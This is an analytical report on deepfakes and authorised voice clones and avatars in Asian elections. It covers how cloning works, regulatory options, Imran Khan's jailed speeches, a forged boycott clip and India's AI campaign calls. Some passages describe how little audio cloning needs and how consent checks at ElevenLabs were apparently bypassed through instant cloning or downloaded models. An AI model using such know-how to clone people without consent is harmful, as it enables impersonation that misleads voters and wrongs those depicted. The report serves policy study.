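# What deepfake rules should permit in elections: authorised voice clones and avatars, deceptive fakes, and the cost of bans in Asia

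## How voice clones and avatars are made, and the four kinds of rule

Synthetic media are audio, images or video that artificial intelligence (AI) has generated or substantially altered. Election campaigns in Asia have used them since 2020. Some politicians have used AI to speak for them because they were in prison, censored or short of money. Imran Khan, a former prime minister of Pakistan, reached his supporters from jail through a clone of his voice. AI has also been used to fake statements by politicians who never agreed to them. Governments have responded with rules that vary widely in breadth, and a rule meant to stop forgeries can also stop a candidate from speaking through a clone. Part of the difficulty is technical, because the same tools and steps produce both honest and forged clips.

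### From recordings to a voice

A voice clone is a speech model fitted to recordings of one person so that it can speak in that person's voice. Recordings are easy to collect for a politician with years of speeches online. Software reduces them to a description of the speaker, which the model uses to read aloud any text the user types.

*Avatar V* (2026), a technical paper from the video company HeyGen, describes a current system that computes a "speaker embedding" from an audio sample as short as ten seconds. The embedding is a set of numbers that captures the speaker's timbre, rhythm, pace and accent. A language model then generates speech as a sequence of small units of sound, much as a chatbot generates words, and the embedding keeps the speech in the speaker's voice. The speaker does not need to have said the sentence or to know the language.

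Makers fit the general model to a speaker in one of two ways, according to *Voice cloning*, a guide from ElevenLabs, which sells such software. An "instant" clone leaves the model unchanged and uses a sample of the speaker's voice as a reference each time it generates speech. Less than two minutes of audio is enough, and ElevenLabs accepts as little as ten seconds in total. The clone is ready at once, but it can drift when the new text calls for a mood that the sample lacks. For a "professional" clone, the company adjusts the model's parameters on a longer set of recordings. The copy then holds up better across moods, which matters if it is meant to sound like a rally. *Instant vs. Professional Voice Cloning*, by Limebear, also for ElevenLabs, puts the requirement at 30 minutes to three hours of clean audio and three to six hours of processing.

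A campaign can do all of this without a company. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) presents speech models that clone a voice from three seconds of audio. The Qwen team released them under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone download, alter and use them for free. Running them takes a suitable computer and some familiarity with software, which is harder than typing into a web page but well within a capable volunteer's ability.

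Consent checks are patchy. Limebear writes that for a professional clone, ElevenLabs has the user record short samples and compares them with the longer recordings. For an instant clone, the user only confirms that they have the right to the voice. ElevenLabs concedes that verification cannot guarantee that a recording belongs to the person who submits it. With a downloaded model, no company checks consent.

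Listeners have trouble telling voice clones from real speech. For *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) cloned 40 voices with the ElevenLabs instant tool, using about four minutes of speech each, and played single sentences to 50 listeners in the UK. The listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the genuine recordings human, a difference that could be due to chance. With 50 new listeners, the figures were 70% and 72%. Voices the software had invented, rather than cloned from a real person, were judged human only about 40% of the time in both tests. The researchers had cleaned up all the audio, and the speakers were not public figures. A voter who has heard a party leader for twenty years may do better, or may recognise the voice and stop listening for faults. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites an experiment with clones of more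 than 200 speakers, in which listeners took a clone and its original for the same person in about 80% of trials and correctly identified a recording as AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

### From a photo or a short video to an avatar

An avatar is a generated moving likeness of a person, realistic or cartoon-like, that speaks supplied words. *BabelFake* (Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach, 2026), a collection of nearly 400,000 clips for testing detection software, covers the main methods for making realistic video. Lip synchronisation redraws the mouth in existing footage to match a new soundtrack. Portrait animation makes a single still picture move, following either an audio track or a video of somebody else's movements. Face swapping lays one person's face over another's and keeps the original sound and expressions, so an actor has to supply the performance.

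Commercial services make the voice and the face in one process. In the system that *Avatar V* describes, the customer supplies a script and a short video of the person, and a voice engine turns the script into audio. An image model builds a still of the person in the chosen setting. A video model then generates the moving picture, using the customer's video throughout as a reference for the person's skin, teeth, and habits of smiling, gesturing and pausing. One part of this model matches the mouth shapes to the individual sounds in the audio, and a last stage sharpens the image. Systems may not always make the voice first. According to *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models...* (2026), a model that generates picture and sound together needs only one small addition and some further training to speak in the voice of a short reference recording.

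Making an avatar now takes little effort. With HeyGen's *Custom Avatar Creator*, people record themselves for 15 seconds on a phone or webcam, read out a consent code on camera, and wait 10 to 15 minutes. A single front-facing photograph is enough for a photo-based version. HeyGen's price list, *The leading AI video generator*, includes a free plan with three watermarked videos a month, each up to a minute long. The watermark works as a rough label, but customers can pay $29 a month to remove it and get more than 175 languages and dialects.

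Fake faces are still somewhat easier to detect than fake voices. In HeyGen's test of its newest model, Avatar 6, raters who saw one clip at a time judged 65.1% of avatar clips real when the soundtrack was the person's own voice, and 56.5% when HeyGen also supplied the voice. They judged 78.9% of genuine recordings real. HeyGen was testing its own product, and its set-up differed from that of Lavan and colleagues, so the comparison is loose.

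Segna and colleagues found that detection software did substantially worse on clips that pair a manipulated picture with genuine sound. Even a perfect detector would establish only that a machine made the clip, not whether the person in it had agreed.

### Four questions inside one word

Such clips are commonly called "deepfakes", and most people who use the word assume that the person imitated did not consent. *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2025) reviewed 826 peer-reviewed papers and found 659 that defined the term, explicitly or implicitly. Of these, 94.7% treated deepfakes as deceptive, and only 16.7% discussed any use that was not (some papers did both). A language model classified the papers, and the researchers checked by hand the 120 for which its reasoning and its answer disagreed. *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, by CIVICUS,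 an international alliance of civil society groups, notes that people often use "deepfake" for all synthetic media, and reserves "cheapfake" for fakes that need only basic editing tools.

In the neutral sense, a deepfake is realistic synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. Legal definitions differ. Under the neutral definition, a candidate's own authorised clip is also a deepfake, because the candidate never spoke the words aloud. Whether a deepfake is deceptive depends on whom it depicts, who wrote the words, whether the depicted person approved them, and what the audience believes.

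In an invented example, a video spreads on messaging apps two days before a city election. It shows Mira Tan, a candidate for mayor, promising to keep the old fish market open. Tan has lost her voice, so the video was generated with AI from a script that her office wrote and she read and approved. A caption tells viewers that the video is AI-generated. This is authorised synthetic speech, which is a voice clone or avatar whose use and words the depicted person has approved.

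If the person on screen is instead a made-up fishmonger who recommends Tan under the same line about AI, the video uses no real person's likeness, so the question of approval does not arise. It is an advertisement with a fictional actor.

If a chatbot drafts the script instead, almost nothing changes as long as Tan reads it before it goes out, since politicians have long delivered words that other people wrote. A problem arises when software composes answers to voters as it speaks, because Tan can then approve the use of her voice without approving each sentence.

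Suppose next that a supporter makes the video from Tan's published programme without asking her, and clearly labels it as an unofficial fan video made with AI. The video doesn't mislead viewers, but it uses her face and voice without permission. Much parody also uses a person's likeness without permission and without misleading anyone.

If the approved video left out the line about AI, viewers would wrongly assume that Tan had been filmed, though they would still be right about what she promises. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls such speeches "fabrication with consent" and makes deception depend on whether the audience knows. People disagree about how much this matters. The omission would matter to voters who care about Tan's health or whether she really speaks the language of the clip, but very little to those who only want to know what she will do about the market.

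A rival's forgery in which Tan appears to promise developers that she will demolish the market is deceptive impersonation, meaning synthetic media that leads the audience to a false belief about what a real person said, did or approved. Taken literally, this definition also covers the approved video without its AI label, because Tan never said the words aloud, and much of the dispute over labels is about whether it should.

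Other ways of sorting political fakes leave out approval. Waghre's *Synthetic Media in Elections and Politics in India* (2026) sorts them by realism and tone. A realistic fake is a "darkfake" if it attacks its subject and a "glowfake" if it flatters them. Fakes that do not look real are "foefakes" when hostile and "fanfakes" when admiring. A glowfake may be the candidate's own work or a stranger's. Liu and colleagues classify fakes by the maker's intent, which is closer to approval, but a harmless joke can still mislead once somebody forwards it without its caption.

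### Four kinds of rule

A campaign-period ban forbids realistic synthetic campaign material for a set time before a vote, whether or not it is labelled. Tan's approved video and the rival's forgery both become unlawful on the day the period starts. Much of the ban's appeal is that officials do not have to find out who approved what or what viewers believed.

A labelling rule allows synthetic campaign material if its maker marks it, visibly or audibly, as AI-generated. Under such a rule, Tan's video is lawful with its line of text and unlawful without it, even though she approved both versions. The European Union's AI Act contains a rule of this kind that applies beyond elections. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Article 50 has since August 2026 required those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that they have done so, with an exception for evidently artistic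 or satirical content.

A deception-based rule applies to synthetic media only if it misleads people or was made without consent. The fan video can meet one of these conditions without the other, so the exact wording decides whether the supporter has broken the law. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) compares American state laws enacted up to 2025 and marks which are explicitly about deception alone. New York's election law is one of them. Wisconsin's covers communications about political or social issues that aim to influence an election, whether or not they deceive anyone.

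A country can also make no special rule and rely on existing law. Defamation, fraud and election offences still apply when a machine produced the recording. Laws on the use of a person's likeness may also help. New York, besides its election law, makes it a misdemeanour to use a living person's picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent, and *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* suggests that an impersonated candidate could seek relief under that provision.

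### The Article 19 test

Bans, labelling duties and rules against deception all limit speech, and international law has a test for such limits. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which binds the states that have joined it, protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds. It permits restrictions only under certain conditions. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, explains these conditions in *General comment No. 34* (2011).

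The restriction must be set out in law, precisely enough for people to know how to behave, and the law may not give officials "unfettered discretion". A ban on "realistic" material leaves unclear how realistic the material must be. The restriction must also serve one of the aims the treaty lists, namely the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. Rules on election deepfakes meet this second requirement fairly easily, because the Committee accepts that a state may limit expression to protect the right to vote, so long as the limits do not impede political debate.

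Necessity and proportionality are harder to show. The measure must be capable of protecting what it is meant to protect, and it must be the least intrusive one that could do so. The burden of proof is on the government, which must show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat. For example, the Committee says that a ban on commercial advertising in one language, meant to protect speakers of another, fails if those speakers could be protected without restricting speech.

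Political speech gets the strongest protection because elections depend on it. The UN Human Rights Committee ties free expression to the right to vote and calls free communication between citizens, candidates and elected representatives "essential". It places a particularly high value on uninhibited debate about public figures, so insulting a politician is not enough to justify a penalty. The protection extends to audio-visual and internet-based means of expression, and so plainly covers a candidate's own avatar. States may never use the clause that permits restrictions on expression to silence advocacy of multi-party democracy, a rule clearly relevant to politicians in jail.

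Speech does not lose this protection just because it is false. The Committee rejects general prohibitions on mistaken opinions and warns against punishing untrue statements about public figures published in error and without malice. But a forged clip of Tan goes further than a false statement about her, because it uses her own voice to make the statement. Supporters of rules against impersonation can cite the same document, under which freedom of expression includes the freedom not to express an opinion, and states must protect people against private acts that impair these freedoms.

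The Committee's positions on election-period restrictions give both sides something to cite. It has objected to limits on the number and type of written campaign materials, bans on door-to-door canvassing, and the blocking of political commentary during election periods. But it has also accepted that a state may restrict opinion polling just before a vote to protect the integrity of the process. A short ban on deepfakes would be timed like the polling restriction, but it would take a campaign tool away from candidates, as limits on written materials do. Whether such a ban is permissible depends largely on whether it is the least intrusive way to protect voters, which is a question of fact. If a label, or a law against deception alone, would protect Tan's voters about as well, the ban is hard to justify.

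## Censored politicians who spoke through a clone

A voice clone matters most to a candidate who has no other way to be heard, and the best-documented example comes from Pakistan. Imran Khan became prime minister in 2018 and lost office in a parliamentary vote in April 2022. His arrest in May 2023 set off riots. From August 2023 he was in jail on charges that he said his opponents had invented to keep him out of the election due on 8 February 2024. According to DW's *Pakistani ex-PM Imran Khan uses AI 'voice clone' from jail* (2023), state censors had banned him from radio and television after the riots, and his party, Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI), could not hold public rallies. The bar on rallies may have been informal, since The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, cited a Pakistani report of an "unspoken ban". On the night of 17 December 2023, PTI held a rally online instead and closed it with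 a speech in a clone of Khan's voice.

### From a cell to a livestream

According to PTI, as reported in Dawn's *Ex-PM Imran uses AI voice clone to campaign from jail* (2023), Khan's lawyers brought shorthand notes for the speech out of Adiala Jail in Rawalpindi, aides expanded them into a full script in his usual style of speaking, and ElevenLabs' software read it aloud in a copy of his voice. The party's media team made the copy from a selection of his old speeches, according to *In the “Year of Elections,” Is AI on the Ballot?* (Ali, 2024). In a post on X that Samaa TV reprinted, Jibran Ilyas, PTI's US-based social media chief, thanked one colleague for obtaining the notes, another for translations, and a third for staying up for 36 hours to finish in time.

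The four-minute recording came at the end of a livestream of about five hours. PTI played it over old footage and still pictures, including AI images of Khan reading in prison. In the script, Khan praises the social media team for its "historic attempt" and says that jail has not weakened him. He also complains that party members are disappearing and that their families face harassment, and asks supporters to vote in large numbers.

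A caption appeared at intervals, describing the audio as the "AI voice of Imran Khan based on his notes". This label is better than most because it discloses that the voice is AI and that Khan supplied notes rather than a finished text. But a viewer who joined between captions would have missed it, and PTI had also placed genuine clips of Khan before and after the cloned part. Azhar Mashwani, who handled social media for Khan, said in Dawn's *PTI blazes a trail with novel use of artificial intelligence* (2023) that the clone was a "60 to 65 per cent match, which made people believe" Khan had really spoken. He did not explain how the match was measured. Ilyas told Ali that the team wanted to give the audience the feeling that Khan was there, along with the disclaimer, though those two aims conflict a little. A business manager in Lahore told a reporter that the speech wasn't very convincing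 and that the grammar was strange.

It was also unclear whether the speech was legal. Azim Chaudhry, a political analyst in Islamabad, told the Associated Press (via Newsday) that the law forbids a criminal to address such rallies "directly or indirectly". If he is right, an old rule about prisoners might have applied to the speech whether or not it was labelled.

### What the audience figures count

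Published figures for the audience range from about 72,000 to more than five million, mostly because they measure different things. The Tribune gave the lowest, 72,487 YouTube viewers within minutes of the start, rising to 89,190 later, which looks like the number watching at one moment. Gulf News reported 1.4 million YouTube views, plus tens of thousands of people watching live on other sites. PetaPixel's *Imran Khan Uses AI Audio and Images to Deliver Speech While Imprisoned* (2023) put the YouTube figure at over 1.5 million. Dawn's 4.5 million covers Facebook, X and YouTube together. PTI itself claimed more than five million across all platforms, according to Lead Pakistan's *PTI holds virtual rally with an AI-generated address of Imran Khan*.

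None of these figures measures how many people heard the clone. It spoke in the last minutes of a very long broadcast, one person can generate several views, and some viewers were probably Pakistanis abroad, not all of whom could vote. Chaudhry put Pakistan's electorate at about 128 million and its social media users at barely 20 million. Even on the party's figure, most voters did not see the stream, though many probably read about it in the next day's papers.

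Some people who wanted to watch could not. NetBlocks, which monitors internet access worldwide, found that major social media platforms were restricted in Pakistan for about seven hours that evening. In a post that Daily Pakistan reproduced, it called the restriction consistent with earlier censorship aimed at Khan and PTI. *Internet Shutdowns*, the Internet Society's log of such events, gives a longer period, from 17:30 on Sunday to 04:00 on Monday, and puts the start of the rally at 21:00. It cites measurements by the Open Observatory of Network Interference that showed trouble connecting to particular social media and video sites.

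Neither set of measurements can show who, if anyone, ordered the disruption. Pakistan's telecom regulator said that it was investigating and that access overall appeared normal, and the caretaker information minister said he had no information. But the timing is hard to put down to chance, because outages also coincided with other PTI events. After another outage at an online PTI event early in 2024, officials spoke of a "failure", while The Record's *Pakistan's internet disrupted during virtual election rally* noted similar outages around PTI events in December and at the beginning of January. The clone let Khan address voters despite his imprisonment and the broadcasting ban, but it could not reach them on a blocked platform.

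### The forged boycott

On 7 February 2024, the day before the vote, another recording in Khan's voice spread on X and Facebook. In it "Khan" announced that PTI would boycott the election.

Most of the text repeated PTI's existing allegations that the authorities had taken away its cricket bat election symbol, that police were detaining its workers, that its candidates were being tortured, and that the Election Commission was compromised. The voice then said, falsely, that the party's candidates and voters would stay away on 8 February because there was no hope of justice. A supporter could agree with the allegations and still be misled about the boycott.

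One post on X, which added that Khan was afraid of losing, had 172,200 views and 574 reposts when Soch Fact Check, a Pakistani fact-checking group, examined it. Gandhi (2024), in *AI Voice Clone Of Imran Khan Falsely Claims He Is Boycotting Polls*, found another post that presented the clip as an audio message Khan had released from jail. This was believable by then because Khan's X account had been publishing cloned messages throughout the campaign, so voters had come to expect to hear his voice even though he had no microphone in jail. The forgery took advantage of that expectation and left out the caption.

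The same day, PTI's official account called the audio fake and blamed "controlled media" for spreading it, though nobody has publicly identified who made the clip. Khan's verified account posted a genuine video of him urging people to vote and to bring everyone they knew, with a note that he had recorded it before his arrest. Zulfi Bukhari, a PTI leader, told Logically Facts (*Imran Khan's PTI to boycott polls?*, 2024) that the audio was fake and that the party had always meant to contest the election.

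Technical analysis also pointed to a fake, with varying confidence. Gandhi tried a detection tool that put the chance that the voice was AI-generated at 59%. Logically Facts consulted Tanmay Srivastava, an audio forensics expert, who heard white noise that somebody seemed to have added afterwards, a flat intonation, and "s" and "t" sounds that were too mechanical. Researchers at IIT Jodhpur, an Indian technical university, ran the clip through four detection models, two of which gave scores above 0.9 and one the maximum of 1. Soch Fact Check could not test the audio itself and called it "likely" AI-generated. Gandhi's article appeared on 9 February, after the polls had closed.

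Proof that the voice in the boycott clip was synthetic would not have distinguished it from PTI's own messages, which sounded "robotic" too. Voters who doubted the clip had better evidence in the party's denial, posted on an account they already knew, and in a real recording of Khan asking for their votes.

Fakes of other PTI politicians carried the same message. Soch Fact Check reported that somebody had altered a video of the candidate Basharat Raja asking for votes so that he seemed to withdraw. An AI-generated clip showed Yasmin Rashid, a candidate then in police custody, backing a boycott. Soch Fact Check traced a similar fake of the PTI lawyer Sher Afzal Marwat to a Facebook profile named "Fact Check". The Express Tribune's *Fractious poll fertile ground for disinformation* (2024) also lists a false boycott call attributed to PTI's main rival, the Pakistan Muslim League-Nawaz. Candidates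 loyal to Khan still won more seats than any party, so the fakes did not stop his supporters from voting in large numbers, but how many voters they kept at home is unknown.

### The victory speech

Two days after the vote, Khan's party released another video in his cloned voice, this time claiming victory. The New York Times' *Imran Khan’s ‘Victory Speech’ From Jail Shows A.I.’s Peril and Promise* (2024) describes a video of about a minute, with a disclaimer about its AI origins. The footage was a real clip of Khan filmed the year before, and only the voice was synthetic. The video was the party's fourth made with AI, according to Malay Mail's *AI-generated party video has Khan claiming victory in Pakistan election* (2024), a story from the news agency AFP.

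*Things are absolutely bonkers in Pakistan right now* (Sloan, 2024) quotes a translation of the cloned-voice speech, which claimed a two-thirds majority. The official count at that point gave Khan's candidates 88 of roughly 250 declared seats, about a third. PTI said that the authorities had rigged the count, and many Pakistanis agreed. A label saying that a voice is synthetic and approved does not address that dispute. If Khan made the claim, he was entitled to make it, and voters could judge it as they would any politician's boast on election night.

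It is harder to say whether the speech was Khan's own. Pakistan voted on Thursday, and the video, which rejected a victory claim by his main opponent, Nawaz Sharif, was online by early Saturday. If the party's usual account is true, Khan learned of Sharif's claim in his cell, wrote notes and got them to his lawyers, and the team made the video, all within a day or so. That is possible, but it is also possible that aides who knew his views wrote most of the speech.

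### Did Khan approve the words?

In the invented case of Mira Tan, the candidate read her script before it went out. None of the accounts of Khan's speeches describes a finished script or recording being sent back to him. They also disagree on who wrote the December speech. The Associated Press reported that Khan wrote it in prison. AFP reported that he sent shorthand that others filled out, and DW reported that his lawyers filled it out. Samaa TV, citing the BBC, said that the lawyers approved the text. If so, the speech had his lawyers' consent, which may not be the same as his own. PetaPixel reported that an adviser told The Times of London that Khan had approved the content, but the adviser worked for the side whose claims are in question.

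The best evidence comes from Khan's own remarks about a different text. In January 2024 The Economist published an essay under his name. A few days later, when reporters were allowed into the jail for a court hearing, he told them that he had dictated points and AI had turned them into an article, according to Dawn. He accepted responsibility for the contents. He also said that a speech would follow on social media and, when asked what form it would take, replied that this was the "era of artificial intelligence", as reported in The Standard's *Imran Khan Claims he ‘Dictated’ Essay for ‘The Economist’*. So about three weeks after the first cloned speech, he spoke to journalists in person and announced another speech instead of objecting. This is good evidence that he approved of the use of his voice, but not that he approved any particular sentence.

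The same episode shows how little outsiders could check. PTI contradicted its own leader the next day by denying that anyone had used AI for the essay, in a statement quoted in The Express Tribune's *Imran’s essay not AI-generated, clarifies PTI*. People close to Khan gave Dawn a third version, in which visitors had passed on things he said and somebody had assembled them. The information minister insisted that Khan had not written it at all. The party and its leader gave different accounts of how an essay was written, so the party's word about a speech should not count for much.

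Usama Khilji, a Pakistani digital rights activist, made the reasonable point that the essay's substance mattered more than who drafted it or with what tool. Prisoners have always sent messages through lawyers and friends, and it would not have seemed odd if an aide had read the same December script aloud on Khan's behalf. The clone carries more authority than an aide because it gives the impression that Khan spoke the words himself. His speeches count as authorised only if one trusts PTI's word that he approved them. Most observers did, and the content was in line with what he had said for years.

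### The consent check

ElevenLabs' own safeguards should have made the clone difficult to produce. According to the company, a customer who wants a professional clone must read a prompt aloud within ten seconds for a voice comparison, and must request a manual check after five failed attempts. A more recent ElevenLabs page says only the owner of a voice can authorise a clone of it. Khan could hardly have recorded the prompt himself. McKay raised this issue at the time in *Former Pakistan PM Imran Khan Uses AI Voice Clone* and asked the company for comment, but the article includes no reply.

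The simplest explanation is that PTI used an instant clone, which skips that comparison. The stilted delivery is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Alternatively, ElevenLabs may have approved the clone by hand. Either way, the check requires the person to be present, so a prisoner will fail it even if he has given his lawyers clear permission. A company that applied it strictly to every clone would have stopped Khan's speeches, but a forger could still have used downloaded software.

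### After the election

PTI's rivals formed a government, and Khan stayed in jail. The victory speech was the last of his cloned addresses to draw wide coverage, though the party may have made others since. The dispute moved to his X account, where posts in his name continued to attack the government.

Investigators have tried to find out who writes Khan's posts on X. In September 2025 he refused to tell them, saying it would endanger the operators' lives, according to The News' *Inflammatory tweets* (2025). Two months later the head of the jail told the Islamabad High Court, which was hearing a citizen's request to block the account, that Khan had no phone and that jammers blocked mobile signals, according to Dawn's *Imran’s X account not operated from prison, Adiala admin tells court* (2025). Mahmood (2026), in *X case*, reports that Khan's lawyer had been unable to consult him despite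 a court order, and that the judge would not proceed until the two had met. The telecom regulator had meanwhile asked X three times to suspend or restrict the account, and X had largely refused, according to Nukta's *X repeatedly rejects Pakistan requests to block Imran Khan’s account, report says*.

In October 2026 PTI itself disowned the account before the court, according to The Express Tribune's *PTI disowns Imran's X account in IHC* (2026). The party's chairman, Gohar Ali Khan, has until 23 December to file a further reply, according to Hussnain's *IHC grants Barrister Gohar more time to submit reply* (2026). PTI may have good legal reasons for disowning the account, but in February 2024 that account was where voters could find the genuine video that answered the boycott fake. If another forged message appeared now, a denial posted there would be less convincing.

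Forgeries have continued, and PTI's own supporters have spread some of them. In June 2025 they shared a video of Gohar urging Pakistanis abroad to protest against the army chief, which Dawn identified as a deepfake. In October 2026 a fake recording made Sohail Afridi, the chief minister of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa province, appear to call Taliban militants his brothers, according to Geo News' *Fact-check* (2026). A month later people shared AI-generated pictures as photographs of Khan meeting his lawyers in jail, according to The Express Tribune's *Viral visuals of Imran Khan meeting his lawyers in Adiala jail* (2026). Real pictures of him in prison are so rare that people have little to compare such images with. The Election Commission's draft rules of October 2026, described in Geo News' *ECP warns political parties against using AI, deepfakes to deceive voters* (2026), would require disclosure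 on AI campaign material and forbid deepfakes that target candidates.

### Other silenced politicians

Outside Pakistan, there are few recorded cases in Asia of jailed, banned or exiled politicians speaking through an approved clone. One reason is that exiles, unlike prisoners, can still speak publicly. Sheikh Hasina, the former prime minister of Bangladesh, fled to India in August 2024, and the interim government banned the activities of her party, the Awami League, in May 2025. She has addressed supporters online in her own voice. Myanmar's exiled opposition leaders can do the same. After the coup of February 2021, the army kept Aung San Suu Kyi too isolated to speak publicly or for anyone to show that she had approved a clone. In Turkey, allies of Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul, read his letters aloud at rallies after his arrest in March 2025. A letter reaches fewer people than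 a speech in a familiar voice, but it raises no question about synthetic media.

In Bangladesh, by contrast, a deepfake was used against an exiled politician. Before the election of January 2024, when Hasina was still in power, Tarique Rahman led the opposition Bangladesh Nationalist Party from abroad. Ali describes an AI-generated video on Facebook in which Rahman seemed to argue that his party should keep quiet about Israel's offensive in Gaza to please the United States. More than 90% of Bangladeshis are Muslim, so the position would have been ruinous. Like Khan, Rahman was a convenient target because he could not appear at home to contradict the fake.

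Elsewhere, some opponents of authoritarian governments have used invented speakers, so no real person had to approve a clone. In February 2024 the exiled Belarusian opposition presented an AI chatbot named Yas Gaspadar as a candidate for parliament, partly to make the point that the police could not arrest it. After Venezuela's disputed election that July, journalists who feared arrest had two avatars, El Pana and La Chama, read their reports so that no reporter's face appeared. Both projects were open about using AI, and neither used a real person's likeness. An invented speaker would not have worked for PTI, because its supporters wanted to hear from Khan.

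## Cheap campaigning: who gained from authorised clones and avatars

Imran Khan used a clone because the state had shut him out. Most other Asian politicians who have used authorised synthetic speech could have spoken for themselves, but chose it because it was cheap or new, or because it reached voters they could not visit. Supporters say it also helps candidates with little money keep up with rich ones. DGAP, a German foreign-policy think tank, called AI an "equalizer" in India's 2024 general election because its low cost let smaller parties run large campaigns. If so, a ban on synthetic campaign material would fall hardest on candidates who cannot afford a film crew. The claim holds up fairly well for the cost of making a clip or a call, but less well for the cost of getting it to voters.

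### Languages the candidate did not speak

The first known use in an Indian campaign was by the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which governs India and is the country's richest party. On the eve of the Delhi state election of 8 February 2020, two 44-second videos of Manoj Tiwari, who led the party's Delhi branch, spread on WhatsApp. In one he attacked Delhi's chief minister, Arvind Kejriwal, in English, and in the other in Haryanvi, a dialect that many migrant workers in the city speak. According to Wired's *Indian Voters Are Being Bombarded With Millions of Deepfakes. Political Candidates Approve* (2024), Tiwari speaks neither language.

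In 2020, a campaign still needed a specialist firm and a human impressionist to make a video like Tiwari's. The Ideaz Factory, a political communications firm, started from a real video of him defending a new citizenship law. Its software could not yet copy his voice well enough, so the firm hired a dubbing artist to imitate him reading the new script. A lip-sync program trained on his speeches then redrew his mouth to match, as the firm's strategist, Sagar Vishnoi, explained in Vice's *We've Just Seen the First Use of Deepfakes in an Indian Election* (2020).

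Neelkant Bakshi, who helped run the Delhi BJP's social media, told Vice that the videos went to 5,800 WhatsApp groups and reached about 15 million people. The 15 million figure is hard to believe, since it is roughly the whole electorate of Delhi. WhatsApp then capped groups at 256 members, so 5,800 full groups would have held fewer than 1.5 million people. Members may have forwarded the videos, but nobody measured that. The BJP lost the election to Kejriwal's party, which won 62 of the 70 seats.

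It is also unclear who approved the videos. Vice reported that the BJP had scripted, vetted and approved the speech. The day after the story appeared, Bakshi said the technology "definitely sounds good" if used positively. Two days later he called the Delhi BJP a "victim" and said somebody had used the technology without the party's consent, according to ThePrint's *Why the Manoj Tiwari deepfakes should have India deeply worried*. The first account is more likely, because Bakshi also admitted that the party had circulated the video. But none of these articles quotes Tiwari, and the videos carried no disclaimer.

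Dubbing is still one of the better arguments for the technology. Matthew Wright, a security researcher at the Rochester Institute of Technology, asked Vice why political leaders should be accessible only to people who can read a translation. Harvard's Ash Center (2024) counts translation among the most beneficial uses of AI in campaigns. India has 22 official languages and far more dialects. National leaders and parties that campaign across the country need translation most, because a candidate for a single seat usually speaks the local language already. In the 2024 campaign the best-known user of AI translation was the prime minister, Narendra Modi.

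### The price of a cloned call

By 2024 Indian companies were routinely selling clones to politicians. One seller was Divyendra Singh Jadoun, a 31-year-old from Ajmer in Rajasthan, who had built a following on Instagram by putting actors' faces into other people's films. He charged 125,000 rupees ($1,500) for an avatar and 60,000 rupees ($720) for a voice clone, rates that Wired described as far below those of the big consultancies. When Wired visited him that April, he had delivered five campaigns for a total of $55,000, an average of $11,000 each.

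Wired watched Jadoun clone Shakti Singh Rathore, a local BJP politician. Rathore spent 15 minutes in front of a green screen, looking into the camera and moving only his lips. His words hardly mattered because Jadoun needed only his voice and face. The software would then generate calls and videos in which Rathore greeted voters by name, mentioned the issues they cared about and asked them to vote for the BJP. Jadoun hoped to reach 300,000 people with them.

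Sellers of AI calls quoted very different savings. Abhishek Pasupulety of iToConnect, which makes the calls, told Wired that a human call centre costs about four rupees per call, eight times as much as AI. Jadoun's firm charged two rupees a minute, according to The Secretariat, and a consultant who had worked for a party in Rajasthan gave Outlook a similar price per call, which is only about half the cost of the call centre. Another estimate, in The Diplomat (2024), was that costs fell by up to 50 times. All these figures come from people with something to sell, but even the highest price is low. At two rupees, a one-minute call to each of Rathore's 300,000 voters would cost 600,000 rupees, about $7,200. A parliamentary candidate in a large state could legally spend 9.5 million rupees in 2024, so a serious candidate without rich backers could have paid for the calls.

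Some modest campaigns did buy these services. Jadoun's clients included independents, according to The Secretariat, and on the day he cloned Rathore he also met Manoj Bhagat, a young candidate from Congress, the main national opposition party. Bhagat hoped that festival greetings in his own voice would help him break into mainstream politics. But most of the clients whom Wired named were well established, including the chief minister of Sikkim, a small Himalayan state. In another state, hundreds of thousands of calls used a clone of Modi's voice, made from online speeches, to endorse a local candidate. Jadoun told Index on Censorship that he knew of no party that had not sought his services, and that the parties came to him through their PR agencies and consultants.

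The volume of calls also favoured large organisations. One of India's biggest business messaging operators told Wired that companies had made more than 50 million calls with cloned voices in the two months before voting began. iToConnect alone made 25 million in two weeks in the southern states of Telangana and Andhra Pradesh.

A personalised call also needs a list of names, numbers and interests, which is harder to get than a voice clone. Rathore had SARAL, an app that more than four million BJP workers used every month. It showed him thousands of local people who had benefited from government schemes such as free gas cylinders. He said the information came "from the party", and Wired calls it a grey area whether a party should have it. An independent candidate can buy the same voice clone but has no such list.

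There is little evidence that the calls won votes. Pasupulety said his company's 20 million calls before a state election in 2023 had worked, because delighted voters turned up at party offices to say the candidate had rung them. His clients included the chief minister of the day, presumably K. Chandrashekar Rao of Telangana, the only Telugu-speaking state that voted that year. Rao lost office. Simon and Altay (2025) argue more generally in *Don't Panic Yet* that AI-driven microtargeting has limited effect, and that personal and social circumstances influence how people vote more than AI content does.

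The delighted voters also did not know they had been listening to a machine. The politicians had authorised the use of their voices, but the calls still misled the people who answered. Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights organisation Witness, told Wired that "delightingly deceiving voters doesn't excuse the deception". Jadoun told Outlook that a call could open with a notice that it was AI-generated. That might spoil some of the effect, since voters were pleased to think the candidate had taken the trouble to ring.

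In 2024 the software couldn't hold a reliable conversation with voters. Jadoun's system for two-way calls turned the voter's speech into text, used a language model to write a reply and read it out in the politician's voice. In the demonstration that Wired saw, it responded late and sometimes repeated one phrase whatever the question. In a trial with real voters it made things up, and in one call it seemed to be screaming. Almost all the calls that Indian voters received were therefore short recorded messages. Language models have improved a great deal since then, and two-way calls are probably practical now.

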